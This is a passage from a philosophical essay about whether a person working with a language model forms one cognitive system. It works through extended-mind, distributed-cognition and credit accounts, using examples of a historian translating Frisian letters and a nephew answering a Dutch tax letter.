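The other reason comes from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's own examples. They allow that a parent may extend a child, even though a parent is highly autonomous. A small child also hardly directs its parents, so the example seems to count against requiring that the person still direct the work.

In *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026) reject the assumption that only non-autonomous systems can extend cognition. They treat integration as having several dimensions and want an account that allows for autonomous AI. They also criticize Hernández-Orallo and Vold for treating every extension as an improvement.

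The second objection is hard to answer because an extender is defined partly by its positive effect. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) imagine a man called Jari who buys a memory enhancer. At first it brings back forgotten incidents. Then it starts to misfire and gives him vivid images of events that never happened, and he reasons from them as he would from real memories. Removing the device would help him, so it fails the removal test, even though it is as closely integrated into his thinking as any device could be. Yet we don't say that people with bad memories have no memories. If extension can make someone worse, then a person's capabilities may shrink when a model becomes part of her thinking, and a test that measures only gains will not detect this.

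Cassinadri and Bianchini borrow three relations from Fasoli's 2017 classification of cognitive artefacts. Roughly, a *constitutive* system is part of the process, a *complementary* one adds to what the person does, and a *substitutive* one does the work in her place. A substitutive system resembles A←E, and a constitutive one resembles A[E]. A complementary system is harder to place because a pencil and a colleague both add to what a person does. Someone using this classification would therefore still have to decide whether the capability belongs to the person or to the pair.

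### Clay that shapes itself

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's category of midtended cognition is meant to describe cases that fall between tool use and partnership. Their first example is a conversation at a conference. You are saying that Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too... and you can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and you accept it and finish the sentence. The opinion and the sentence are both yours, although your colleague supplied the sentence's most important word.

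They think that work with generative AI is often like this, and so is closer to social cognition than to Otto's use of his notebook, though not the same as it. The usual examples of extended cognition involve passive objects. Even a potter whose design emerges as the clay responds to her hands is the only one with a purpose. With generative AI, it is as if the clay began to shape itself in anticipation of her movements, drawing on the history of pottery and on everything she has made before. There are then two sources of purposeful change. Their other example is a smart racket that changes a player's stroke in ways she doesn't notice, while she feels in full control.

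Although this seems to make the model a partner, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo treat its interventions as part of the person's intentional process, just as the word "abstruse" was part of your sentence. If they are right, the person can still hold the capability when the system generates content of its own, which is another reason to doubt the rule against autonomy.

However, their account covers only part of the historian's work. They place midtended cognition between the activity of neurons and conversation, in which people exchange complete utterances. A model that finishes her sentences as she types fits this description well. When it returns a full draft and she replies with a correction, the exchange is closer to ordinary conversation, which strengthens the case for calling her and the model a pair.

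All of these accounts start from the person, whereas Smart's *Human-Extended Machine Cognition* starts from the machine. It argues that human beings can sometimes be among the physical parts that carry out a machine's cognitive process. Smart applies the parity principle to judge whether a machine's process is cognitive.

Suppose the overnight agent gets stuck on the two red sisters and messages the historian. She replies "two meadows", and the agent corrects the passage. Swapping the letters in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation gives E[A], a model extended by a person. Their definition allows this, since they say that humans could enhance AI systems too. If she never answered, the agent would lose the benefit of her knowledge, so she passes the removal test. One text message is not much coupling, and it may be more accurate to say that the agent consulted her. But if it asked her forty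 questions every night, it would be hard to explain why she can't extend the model when it can extend her.

Smart allows for extension in both directions. The historian might be able to translate the letter with the model as part of her thinking, and the model might be able to translate it with her as part of its processing. Both claims could be true, but neither implies that the pair itself has the capability.

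### Whose success is it?

We might try to settle the matter by asking who deserves the credit. Many philosophers of knowledge hold that you know something only if you deserve credit for getting it right, which you earn by using your own cognitive abilities well. Duncan Pritchard accepts that knowledge involves cognitive ability but sees no reason why an ability must lie entirely inside the head. Wheeler works out the consequences in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*.

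Wheeler begins with experiments in which people typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would delete them. Those who expected deletion later recalled more, while being told to remember the statements had no significant effect. In a follow-up, people tended to remember where the computer had stored a statement when they hadn't remembered the statement itself. Wheeler asks whether such a person knows the facts or only knows how to find them. The person knows the facts if the computer is part of their cognitive system, but only knows how to find them if they merely depend on it.

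The same question arises for capabilities when the historian's connection to the model drops. A tennis player without a racquet can still serve and lacks only the opportunity. On the embedded view, the historian has likewise lost only an opportunity. She can still work well with a model, but she could never translate the letter by herself. On the extended view, losing the connection is more like losing an arm, because she lacks part of the ability itself until the connection returns.

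Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app. She gets around the city very well, but would have almost no sense of direction without the app. If the app is only an opportunity, her ability is to follow an app well, and any driver with the same habits has it too. If the app is part of her, she knows the city, at least while her phone has power. The difference might not matter to a passenger as long as the phone works.

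Wheeler also discusses Otis, a chemistry student invented by the philosopher Ken Aizawa. Otis skips his classes, smuggles cards copied from the textbook into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor objects, he argues that the cards are part of his extended mind. She replies that his performance didn't involve the capacities the exam was meant to test. Wheeler thinks this reply is less decisive than it seems. Otis made the cards just before the exam, so they haven't been part of his ordinary thinking. If he had relied on them for years, someone could argue on appeal that the cards had become part of his memory, and so he had committed the chemistry to memory.

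Credit thus depends on where we draw the boundary of the person, so we can't use credit to find that boundary. Wheeler's example is Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman with a terrible memory who bought slaves, had them learn poetry by heart and believed he therefore knew whatever they knew. Wheeler thinks Sabinus was right to link credit to ownership and wrong only about the kind of ownership. A resource is yours in the relevant sense if it is properly integrated with the rest of your thinking. Paying for a subscription to a language model gives you only the kind of ownership Sabinus had over his slaves.

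Telakivi and colleagues conclude that where a person's cognition ends and where their agency ends are separate questions. They hold that a morally responsible agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about moral reasons, and act on that deliberation. They imagine Riku, who can't read other people's emotions and gets a helmet that reads them for him. He becomes responsible for how he treats people he has upset, because he can now tell that he has upset them. They also imagine Reko, whose AI assistant plans his days until his choices are no longer his own. It seems natural to count Riku's helmet as part of the responsible agent and Reko's assistant as an obstacle to his agency, even if both devices are equally part of their users' thinking.

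That asymmetry may be reasonable for responsibility, which concerns what we can fairly demand of people, but it would be a bad rule for capabilities. If we counted the model as part of the system only when it helped, extended people would look more capable than they are.

### Pasting in a question and copying the answer

The historian's nephew, who doesn't read Dutch, receives another letter from the Dutch tax office, this time asking whether he rented out his flat last year and on what terms. He pastes the letter and his rental contract into the chat model. The model writes a correct reply in Dutch, which he copies into the form and sends.

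The nephew has outsourced the work on Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account, and the model has the capability to answer the letter. He passes the removal test, since he could not have replied without the model, but he isn't coupled to it. Cassinadri and Bianchini would presumably call the relation substitutive. They could doubt that the model extended him without appealing to its autonomy, because so little connects the two. His thinking isn't midtended either, since he never began a sentence for the model to finish. Smart's reversal looks more promising, because the model needed someone to bring it the letter and deliver the reply, but the nephew supplied no thinking, so he served at most as its hands. A DeepMind employee had a similar role in 2016, when he placed the stones on the board for the Go program AlphaGo, whose skill beat the champion Lee Sedol.

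The nephew may still deserve some credit. Wheeler thinks that a person who looks up a fact on her phone, from a source she knows to be reliable, earns credit for what she then believes. If the nephew has good reason to trust the model on Dutch tax, he can take credit for choosing it and perhaps for knowing that the reply is right, but not for understanding the tax rules. Millions of people could have asked the model and received much the same answer, so we learn little about him from his success.

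Other users contribute more than the nephew, who supplied no ideas. Bianchini (2026), in *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*, discusses people who supply all the ideas for a text and have a model write it. They can claim the ideas, but the text is poor evidence that they can write. Bianchini worries that students who work this way may lose the ability to write independently.

The nephew is still responsible for the form, because nobody manipulated him and he could have asked a Dutch friend to check it. If the reply had been wrong, the tax office would have fined him for a mistake in a language he can't read. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that companies may exploit this by selling AI as an aid to a person where the law forbids it to act alone, so that the person takes the blame when it fails.

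## What does distributed cognition say about what a pair can do?

Researchers who study distributed cognition start with a task, whereas to decide whether a model is an extender, a partner or a replacement, we start with one person and ask what the model does for her. Their method developed on the bridges of US Navy ships in the 1980s, and it needs few changes to work on a conversation with a language model.

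### How a ship finds its position

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats a ship's navigation team as a single computational system. His main example is the team on a helicopter carrier he calls the Palau, passing through San Diego harbour. Up to ten people share the work and usually fix the ship's position every three minutes.

Bazerman (1996) describes the cycle in his *Review Symposium* review of the book. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, look through sights at three landmarks the team has already chosen. Suppose one landmark is a water tower to the north-east. The observer reads 047 degrees off a compass scale and reports the number over the intercom. On the bridge, a recorder writes it in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets 047 on a hoey, a tool like a protractor, and draws a line at that angle through the tower on the chart. The ship is somewhere on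 that line. The other two landmarks give two more lines. The three lines form a small triangle, and the team takes the ship to be inside it.

The direction of the tower starts as a reading on a scale, then becomes a spoken number, a written number and finally a pencil line. Hutchins calls this the propagation of representational state. The computation consists of passing information from one medium to the next, changing its form each time. The observer only has to find a tower and read three digits. Nobody works out the position in their head or is aware of everything going on at once.

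Tools can also change what a person has to do. *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* (Hutchins, 2010) describes the three-minute rule, which navigators use to find a ship's speed. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship that covers *d* yards in three minutes is travelling at 20 × *d*/2,000, or *d*/100, knots. Instead of doing this sum, the navigator sets a pair of dividers to the distance between two successive positions, taken three minutes apart, and moves them to the scale on the chart. If he reads 1,500 yards, he ignores the last two zeros and gets a speed of 15 knots.

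Seifert and Hutchins found in *Learning from Error* that the teams made mistakes surprisingly often but caught and corrected nearly all of them. They could do this partly because they plotted a third line. Two lines are enough to fix a position, but they will usually cross somewhere even if one of them is wrong. A third line that misses the crossing makes the triangle bigger, so the plotter can see that something is wrong. The plotter is also well placed to find the cause, because crew members start by taking bearings and move up through the jobs in the same order as the information does. The plotter has therefore already done the observer's job and knows how people get it wrong.

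To know how reliable the team is, you would need to know who sees whose work as well as how often each sailor misreads a scale. Hutchins concludes more generally that groups must have cognitive properties that we can't predict from the properties of their members. He thinks a group sometimes does worse than one person would, and he concludes from computer simulations that more communication isn't always better.

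### How a cockpit remembers

An airliner has to slow down before it lands, but its wings give less lift at low speeds, so the crew extends panels on the wings, called slats and flaps, in several stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. The crew therefore has to work out new speeds for every landing and have them ready at a busy moment.

Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, describes how the crew of an MD-80 keeps track of its speeds for landing. About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a display and opens a booklet at the matching card. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with only the slats out, and 128 for landing with the flaps fully extended. He puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers called speed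 bugs to those speeds on the rim of his own airspeed dial. Later, as the plane slows and the needle nears a marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the next setting without needing to recall the number or even read it.

Hutchins thinks speed bugs leave the pilot's memory no better than before, so it is a mistake to call them memory aids, as people usually do. With them, the pilot judges whether a needle is close to a speed bug instead of recalling a number. In Hutchins's view, the cockpit remembers the speeds, partly in the pilots' heads but mostly in the card and the speed bugs. He calls this memory because the crew and their instruments create a record, keep it, and use it later to organise what they do.

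Similarly, the model doesn't have to improve the historian's Frisian, because instead of reading Frisian, she now judges whether an English sentence makes sense as a remark about a village she knows well.

### Tracing a conversation with a model

*Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) counts any transfer of information from one medium to another as an interaction, so the screen has no special status. The historian's work on the letter begins with such a transfer, from ink to photograph.

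The historian's prompt contains the photograph and her request, but not what she knows about the village, because she doesn't yet know which part of that will matter. The prompt goes into the *context window*, the material that a model can take into account at one time, along with any saved notes that the software adds. The model then produces a draft that gives an English reading of every phrase but doesn't show which readings are guesses. When the historian checks the draft and gets to the two red sisters, the phrase reminds her of the meadows, and she types in a fact about them that the letter relies on but never explains. The context window then contains the letter, the draft and the fact, and the next draft corrects both the passage and the later sentence that depended on it.

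Suppose she had fixed the passage in her own word processor instead. That passage would be right, but the correction would never have reached the model's context window. The later sentence would still be wrong unless she spotted that too, and the model might well translate the word for "meadows" as "sisters" again in the next letter. Her score on a single passage wouldn't reveal this problem, but tracing where the information goes does.

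Like the speed card, the context window keeps the relevant facts available while the job lasts. But both pilots can read the whole card, while the historian may not see every note the software has added to the window. In a very long conversation, early material may also drop out of the window.

The draft also had nothing like a third bearing, which exposes errors because the observer takes it separately. Its two mistakes agreed only because the model had fitted the second to the first. The historian can check the phrase independently against her knowledge of the fields, but she has no similar check for the verb endings.

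Seifert and Hutchins say that to detect an error, someone needs access to it, an expectation of what is correct, attention, and a perspective from which the error stands out. The historian's nephew has access to every word of his Dutch tax reply and could give it his full attention, but he has no idea what a correct reply would look like. The historian is better placed to detect errors, but unlike the plotter, she has never done the work she is checking.

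Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, argue that delegation makes checking harder. People normally plan, write and review more or less at the same time, and do much of their thinking while they write. With a language model, they plan, delegate and review. Yukita and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which students who had written essays with ChatGPT struggled to quote from them, and many could not recall their topic a few weeks later. Yukita and colleagues recommend having the model write short passages that the user can inspect one at a time, although they had not tested their designs. Going phrase by phrase would at least give the historian more chances to remember something useful than a finished translation would.

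### Where to draw the boundary

We could trace information just as easily through the nephew's exchange with his chat model, or from one part of a single brain to another. Hutchins (2013) accepts this in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, where he calls distributed cognition a way of looking at all cognition and says that no experiment could prove or disprove it. So a successful trace can explain how a pair succeeded, but it isn't evidence that the pair has a capability, because someone still has to show that the success is reliable.

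Some boundaries explain more than others. Hutchins says that the skull is exactly the right boundary for some purposes, but that for others a boundary at the skin cuts through the interactions we want to understand. He later suggested looking at where information flows most densely. Information flows densely in both directions between the historian and her model. The nephew sends one message and gets one back, and nearly all the processing in between happens inside the model, so a boundary around the model alone would miss very little.

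Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded cognitive systems engineering in the early 1980s, draw a system's boundary by what the system does, whatever its parts are made of. They call people and machines that together keep a process under control a *joint cognitive system*. Roughly, in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), they count something as part of the system if it matters to the system's function and the system can control it. Anything that matters but that it can't control is part of the environment. When someone drives to work, the car is part of the system, while the weather belongs to the environment.

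If the function is to translate letters from the village, the system includes the historian, the assistant and the saved notes. The company that provides the model matters a great deal, but the historian can't stop it from replacing the model, so the company is part of the environment. If the function is to publish an edition, the system also includes an editor.

A functional definition also lets us postpone the difficult question of whether the historian collaborates with the model or exploits it as a resource. Theiner, in *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, associates collaboration with distributed cognition and exploitation with extended cognition. He examines this contrast in animals, where our human-centred understanding of it starts to fail. It may fail for language models too, but the historian and the model perform the same function either way.

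However, it is easy to define a function too broadly. If the function is to get a correct reply to the tax office, the nephew and his model form a joint system, because he fetches the letter and files the form. But if the function is only to compose a correct reply in Dutch, he plays no part in it. We therefore have to specify the function before asking what performs it.

Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, proposes treating the interaction as the basic unit, because finished products don't show how the participants adapted to each other. That seems a good way to study how pairs work, but it is a poor way to identify what holds a capability. An interaction ends, and whatever holds a capability must be able to try again later.

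### When is a group more than a sum?

A system's abilities might be only the sum of what its members could do separately. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt gave four conditions that a property of a whole must meet to be merely aggregate, and treated any other property as emergent. The weight of a heap of stones meets all four. It doesn't change if you rearrange the stones or swap one for another of the same kind. Adding or removing stones changes only the amount of weight. You can split the heap and put it back together without changing the total. The stones also don't affect one another's weight.

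Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, use Wimsatt's account to argue that groups have cognitive capacities of their own. They look at particular capacities, such as group memory and problem solving, rather than trying to define cognition in general. They argue that these capacities depend on how the group is organised and go beyond the sum of what its members can do.

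In a 1991 experiment, Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested the memory of people who were dating, pairing some with their own partner and others with a stranger. The real couples remembered more between them than the strangers did. But when the experimenters told each person which topics to memorise, the strangers did better, presumably because the instructions disrupted a division of labour that the couples already had. Replacing one partner with a similar person therefore changed how much the two could remember together.

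Swapping also matters for the historian and her model. Another historian with equal skill who had never studied the village would not recognise the Red Sisters. One with the same knowledge of the village might do nearly as well, although she wouldn't know where this particular model tends to go wrong. So the effect of a swap depends on which historians we count as the same kind of part. If the historian and the model traded roles, the pair would fail, because she would have to read the Frisian, which she can't do.

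The condition about adding and removing parts suits crowds better than pairs. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, we can remove one person and still have a crowd's guess. If we remove the model from the pair, the historian's score falls from 18 letters in 20 to 2. We could describe this as a change in amount, or we could say that the capability is gone, because 2 in 20 isn't reliable.

We can apply the condition about splitting by supposing that the two work separately and someone combines the results. The historian writes down every local fact she can think of, and the model translates with her list in its prompt. This would work for the Red Sisters if her list included them. But she would have to choose what to list from everything she knows about the village, without seeing a draft that would remind her of the relevant facts.

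That leaves interaction between the parts. Suppose the model gets 9 of the 20 letters right by itself. If the historian and the model each translated all 20 alone and an infallible judge picked the better version every time, they would get at most 2 + 9 = 11. If the pair gets 18 right, at least 7 of those must come from working together, as long as the model had as many attempts alone as in the conversation. Interaction can also do harm, since a fluent draft might stop the historian from noticing a phrase she would have puzzled over in the original. If the pair got only 5 letters right, its performance would fail Wimsatt's condition just as clearly, so emergence in this sense doesn't guarantee quality.

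These conditions are also very easy to fail, and Wimsatt thought that few properties meet all of them. The nephew and his model fail because they could not exchange roles, yet anyone else could have pasted in the letter with the same result. We learn much more about whether a particular person contributes to a capability by replacing her with someone else than by rearranging the parts.

A joint capability doesn't have to be emergent either. The two piano movers hold theirs jointly, even though their forces more or less add up. We can use Wimsatt's conditions to judge how far a capability depends on organisation, but not whether it belongs to the pair.

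### Cognition without a knower

In *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007), the philosopher of science Ronald Giere resisted the step from saying that a cockpit remembers to saying that it knows things. He agreed that people and instruments can carry out a cognitive process together, but held that only the people are agents and only they know anything. He compared a cognitive system to a farm, which is called an agricultural system because of what it produces, not because it is itself a farmer. On his view, the whole team and its instruments fix the Palau's position, but only the people on the bridge know where the ship is.

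The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina argued that in the huge physics experiments at CERN, the experiment itself replaces the individual as the knower, because hundreds of people contribute to each result and no single physicist can vouch for all of it. Theiner and colleagues also think we should be open to group-level cognition. They say that anyone who rules it out in advance has to explain why cognitive properties should be confined to one level of organisation. They also argue that their account avoids the main objection to extended cognition, which is that interacting closely with something doesn't make it part of your cognition.

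The philosopher Kirk Ludwig replies in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that solving problems together doesn't show that the group itself has cognition. We often say that a committee solved a problem when we mean only that its members did, each contributing some of the thinking. On this reading, "the pair translated the letter" doesn't require a third thinker besides the historian and the model.

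Giere's position seems right, at least for pairs like this one. Knorr Cetina's argument is most persuasive when no individual can take in the whole result. The historian can't vouch for the grammar, but she can read the entire translation, understands it and has reasons to believe it. If anyone knows what the letter says, she does. Her capability to produce such translations with the model is a separate matter, because a capability, as defined here, requires reliable success but not a knower.

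Distributed cognition therefore allows the claim that this historian and this model can translate letters from this village when they work in a certain way. It doesn't imply that they share a mind. The claim has to specify how they work, because that can change without anyone deciding to change it. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) describes how people developed a new division of labour as each adapted to what looked like their own local task. He argues that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

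Pairs can drift into worse arrangements in the same way. If the historian gradually stopped going through the letters phrase by phrase and began skimming finished drafts at the end of the day, the pair might no longer be able to translate the letters, even though the person and the model were the same.

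## Is close interaction enough to make two things one cognitive system?

The case for counting a language model as part of a person's thinking has so far rested on how closely the two work together. The historian uses her assistant every day, trusts its grammar and passes corrections back to it. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think such evidence could never be enough.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is to infer that something is part of a cognitive process because it is coupled to one. The paper opens with a joke in which Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that it was coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that control a muscle are tightly coupled to it, but they aren't part of the muscle. Similarly, the historian's reliance on the model would show only that the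 model affects her thinking.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. After all, Clark and Chalmers also appealed to parity. But the joke still raises a fair question for them about what, besides coupling, makes something part of a person's thinking.

### What a notebook lacks

Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something is part of a cognitive system depends on what kind of process goes on inside it. To judge that, we need a *mark of the cognitive*, a feature that separates cognitive processes from all others. They admit that psychology has no established account of such a mark, and they propose two of their own.

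One is *underived content*. A white flag means surrender because people agreed that it should, so its content is derived. Your thought about a tree is about a tree without any such agreement, presumably because of some natural relation between thoughts and trees. Adams and Aizawa hold that a process with no underived content isn't cognitive. On their view, nothing that happens in Otto's notebook is cognitive, because ink marks mean what they do only by convention.

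A language model is a harder case. Its input and output words are as conventional as Otto's, but training automatically set the billions of numbers in between, and nobody decided what each should stand for. Adams and Aizawa argue that brain states don't get their meaning by convention, since people would have to pick out a particular state and agree on its meaning, which we can't do. Developers didn't assign meanings to a model's internal states this way either.

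The objection that a model's internal states owe any meaning they have to the human text it learned from resembles an argument about people that Adams and Aizawa have already rejected. Clark pointed out that we sometimes reason by picturing overlapping circles, and that the overlap stands for shared members only by convention. Adams and Aizawa replied that the convention is just part of the mental image's history. Nobody could have pictured a car before somebody invented cars, but the picture doesn't get its meaning from an agreement among inventors. If this reply works for mental circles, it seems to work for a model too.

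A lack of conventional meaning doesn't show that a model has underived content. A pebble has no conventional meaning because it has no meaning at all. The model would still have to satisfy some theory of how natural things come to have meaning, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right.

The other mark is the right kind of causal process. Human perception and memory follow characteristic laws, such as Weber's law, under which the smallest difference we can notice grows roughly in proportion to the size of what we are comparing. Adams and Aizawa think the evidence shows that tools work differently. They point out that brains can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while DVD players, personal computers, phones and other devices can't.

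Machines now do all three, so those examples no longer separate brains from everything else. But a machine can do them by a very different process. For example, a model might translate Frisian better than any living person without following any of the laws in psychology textbooks.

If a model did bear both marks, it would be a much better candidate for cognition than a notebook, but it might be a worse candidate for being part of the historian. She has cognitive processes of her own, and if the model does too, they may be two cognitive systems exchanging messages, as when she talks to a colleague. Adams and Aizawa's point about coupling also applies to two thinkers, since interacting closely doesn't make them one cognitive system.

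### Can a pair have a migraine?

Dror and Harnad (2008), in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They hold that cognitive states are mental states and that mental states are felt. They use a migraine to stand for any felt state. If a bill gives the US Congress a headache, each member may have one, but Congress has no additional headache of its own. By the same reasoning, the historian and her model could have at most one migraine each, and never a shared one.

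They do allow that a machine could think. A robot that could do everything people do, so well that we couldn't tell it from a person, would almost certainly have mental states. But it would be a separate thinker, and a group of such robots would only be collaborating. So the model is either a tool or a second thinker, and it isn't part of the historian in either case.

Dror and Harnad also worry about where extension would stop. If a phone number on a piece of paper is part of your thinking, then everything in the library, on the Web and in the head of anyone you might ask seems to be part of it too. It would no longer be clear whose thinking it was. They compare this to calling bread part of a toaster's state, which we could do, but which would teach us nothing more about toasters or bread.

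One of Dror and Harnad's own examples is a problem for the view that only felt states are cognitive. You can't remember who wrote a line of verse, so you go to bed, and in the morning you remember that it was Longfellow. Your brain found the name while you slept, and you felt that search no more than you feel a search on Google's computers. On that view, your brain's search wasn't cognitive either. They recognize the difficulty, and in their overview they leave it to the reader to decide whether the unfelt machinery of thought could include Google.

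The migraine test is a good reason to deny that the historian and the model share a mind. But she also doesn't feel most of what her own brain does when she reads, so we can't use the test to decide which unfelt processes are part of translating a letter.

### The right kind of coupling

Wilson and Clark concede in *How to Situate Cognition* that merely coupling something to a person doesn't make it part of her mind. But they think the right kind of coupling is much of what does, even for things inside the head. Your hippocampus, a part of the brain that matters for memory, would no longer be part of your working mind if it sat in your skull with no connection to anything else, but it would be if it sat in a distant vat and exchanged signals with the rest of your brain just as it does now.

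They also deny that every part of a cognitive system must itself be cognitive. David Chalmers suggested comparing this to a leader, who is a leader because of her relations to people who aren't leaders themselves. Otto and his notebook could likewise together have underived content even if the notebook alone has none. And if we met Martians whose memories didn't follow the laws of human memory, we would still say that they remember things.

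If Wilson and Clark are right, the historian can supply whatever cognition requires, and we needn't settle whether a model's internal states have underived content. Their reply works well for notebooks but less well for a model that is itself a thinker, because showing that a part needn't think doesn't show that one thinker can be part of another.

Wilson and Clark respond to the worry about spread by pointing to the conditions that Otto's notebook meets, which they consider so strict that probably no real notebook would meet them. The conditions are partly meant to exclude anything more like an "independent oracle" that the person consults through her senses. A chat window, where she types a question and reads the answer, is uncomfortably close to such an oracle. However, these conditions apply only to lasting extensions of a mind. Wilson and Clark also accept temporary extended systems,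 which people put together for one task and then abandon. So a library might still be part of someone's thinking for an afternoon, even if it doesn't qualify as a lasting extension.

Adams and Maher propose a different limit, that cognition is spread across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. The historian signs the translation and answers reviewers who dispute the meadows, and nobody would send the objections to her and the model jointly. By that standard, she looks more like a responsible person using an excellent tool than part of a single cognitive system.

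### Using the world without absorbing it

The philosopher Robert Rupert thinks we can explain everything of interest without extending the mind. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he defends the embedded view, on which thinking depends very heavily, and often in surprising ways, on things outside the body, but those things are not part of the thinking. Suppose you want to speak to a friend in a room where nothing else is alive. You could compare everything you see with a detailed mental picture of her, but it is much easier to look for the thing that moves. On this view, you save mental work by relying on a fact about the room, but the room is not part of your thinking.

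Rupert warns against inferring that something is part of cognition because we can't understand cognition without it. To understand why Germany invaded Poland, you need to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but the economy wasn't part of the invasion. He treats the extended and embedded views as rival explanations of the same facts. He thinks that if they explain those facts equally well, we should prefer the embedded view because it changes less of what we already believe.

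Wilson and Clark answer with a parody. Someone could grant that thinking depends on the whole brain but insist that only one neuron really thinks, while the rest of the brain supports it. We reject that view because we can explain more by studying larger groups of neurons. Wilson and Clark expect that we will sometimes explain more by studying systems that include tools, too.

Rupert (2019) argues in *What Is a Cognitive System?* that decades of successful experiments on individual people suggest there is at least one integrated system inside the skin. Anyone who believes in an extended system has to accept this inner system too, along with the tools and the points where the two meet. He concludes that calling the whole collection another cognitive system adds nothing unless the collection is integrated in the same way as the inner system.

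His measure of hanging together is the *conditional probability of co-contribution*. It rests on the idea that intelligence is flexible because a lasting set of mechanisms can work in many combinations on many tasks. For each kind of intelligent behaviour, we take every group of two or more mechanisms that have contributed to it. We split each group in two in every possible way and work out how likely one part is to contribute given that the other does. We then rank these probabilities, keep those above the natural gap between high and low, and count how often each mechanism appears in the ones we kept. The mechanisms whose counts fall above a second gap make up the cognitive system.

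On Rupert's account, mechanisms can belong to one cognitive system without interacting, as long as they tend to contribute to the same tasks. His answer to Adams and Aizawa's question therefore has little to do with coupling.

### Counting contributions

The full calculation grows quickly. Four mechanisms already give 50 probabilities for a single kind of behaviour. Comparing mechanisms only two at a time keeps an invented example manageable.

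Suppose the historian and her nephew each have just three inner mechanisms, which recognise words, retrieve memories and control attention, and that all three contribute to everything they do. They do five kinds of task: reading difficult documents, writing, planning, conversation and finding their way. The model is the fourth mechanism.

The nephew uses the model for 4 of every 100 difficult documents and for nothing else. When he recognises words in a difficult document, the model is seldom involved:

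P(model | word recognition) = 4/100 = 0.04

But whenever the model contributes, so does his word recognition:

P(word recognition | model) = 4/4 = 1

The same goes for memory and attention, so the model appears in 3 high probabilities. Each inner mechanism appears in 21, of which 20 are with the other two inner mechanisms (4 in each of the five tasks) and 1 is with the model.

The historian uses her model for 95 documents in 100, so the first probability rises to 0.95. The model now appears in 6 high probabilities for that task, but its total is still only 6 if she uses it for nothing else. If she also starts using it for 90% of her writing, 85% of her planning and 5% of her conversations, its total rises to 6 + 6 + 6 + 3 = 21.

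| User | Count for the model | Count for each inner mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Nephew, a few documents | 3 | 21 |
| Historian, documents only | 6 | 22 |
| Historian, documents, writing and planning | 21 | 27 |

To be part of the historian's cognitive system, the model has to help with many kinds of task, not just be used daily. Rupert therefore expects that special-purpose tools won't qualify, but he leaves open that something like an iPhone could. A general-purpose language model seems a stronger candidate than a phone was in 2019.

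Whether 21 is high enough depends on where the gap falls, which in turn depends on all the mechanisms the example leaves out. The part of the historian's brain that recognises faces might well score below 21, since it does little for her writing or planning. Excluding that part from her cognitive system would be awkward, but so would including it while excluding the model.

The result also depends on how finely we divide the tasks. If answering Dutch tax letters is a separate kind of task, the nephew uses the model every time, and the probability is 1 even though he does it only twice a year. Rupert makes the same point about concerts. He has seen the band Yes twice, and the singer Jon Anderson was there both times, so his probability of seeing Anderson at a Yes concert is 1. Rupert leaves the question of how to divide tasks to future research.

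Models that run in data centres raise another difficulty. Rupert wants the parts of a cognitive system to be particular things that contribute repeatedly, and he excludes light partly because no single photon helps us see more than once. If one copy of the model answers the historian on Monday and another on Tuesday, it isn't obvious that any particular thing contributes repeatedly, apart from her saved notes.

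Rupert's 2019 version covers both a person's history and what each mechanism would contribute in realistic situations that haven't come up. That brings it closer to a measure of dispositions, so a model the historian has just started using could qualify without years of use.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they decide which cells belong to the mechanism behind an ability. The philosopher Carl Craver used their methods as the basis for a rule he called *mutual manipulability*. Roughly, something is part of a mechanism if changing it changes what the whole mechanism does, and changing what the whole mechanism does changes it.

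Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, applies the rule to extended cognition and illustrates it with research on touch. In the 1960s, researchers vibrated monkeys' skin and found neurons in the brain that fired in time with the vibration. In a 1998 experiment, another team trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster. The monkeys did just as well when the team replaced one of the vibrations with electrical stimulation of those neurons. Engaging the monkeys in the task changed the neurons' activity, and stimulating the neurons affected performance on the task, so the neurons are very probably part of the mechanism.

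The rule is meant to distinguish a mechanism's parts from things that are merely tightly coupled to it. A toaster won't work without electric current, but the generator isn't part of the toaster. Active neurons draw extra blood, but Kaplan doesn't count the blood flow as part of the signalling, because the flow doesn't affect the signalling. He thinks the rule lets us test claims about extended cognition without first agreeing on a mark of the cognitive.

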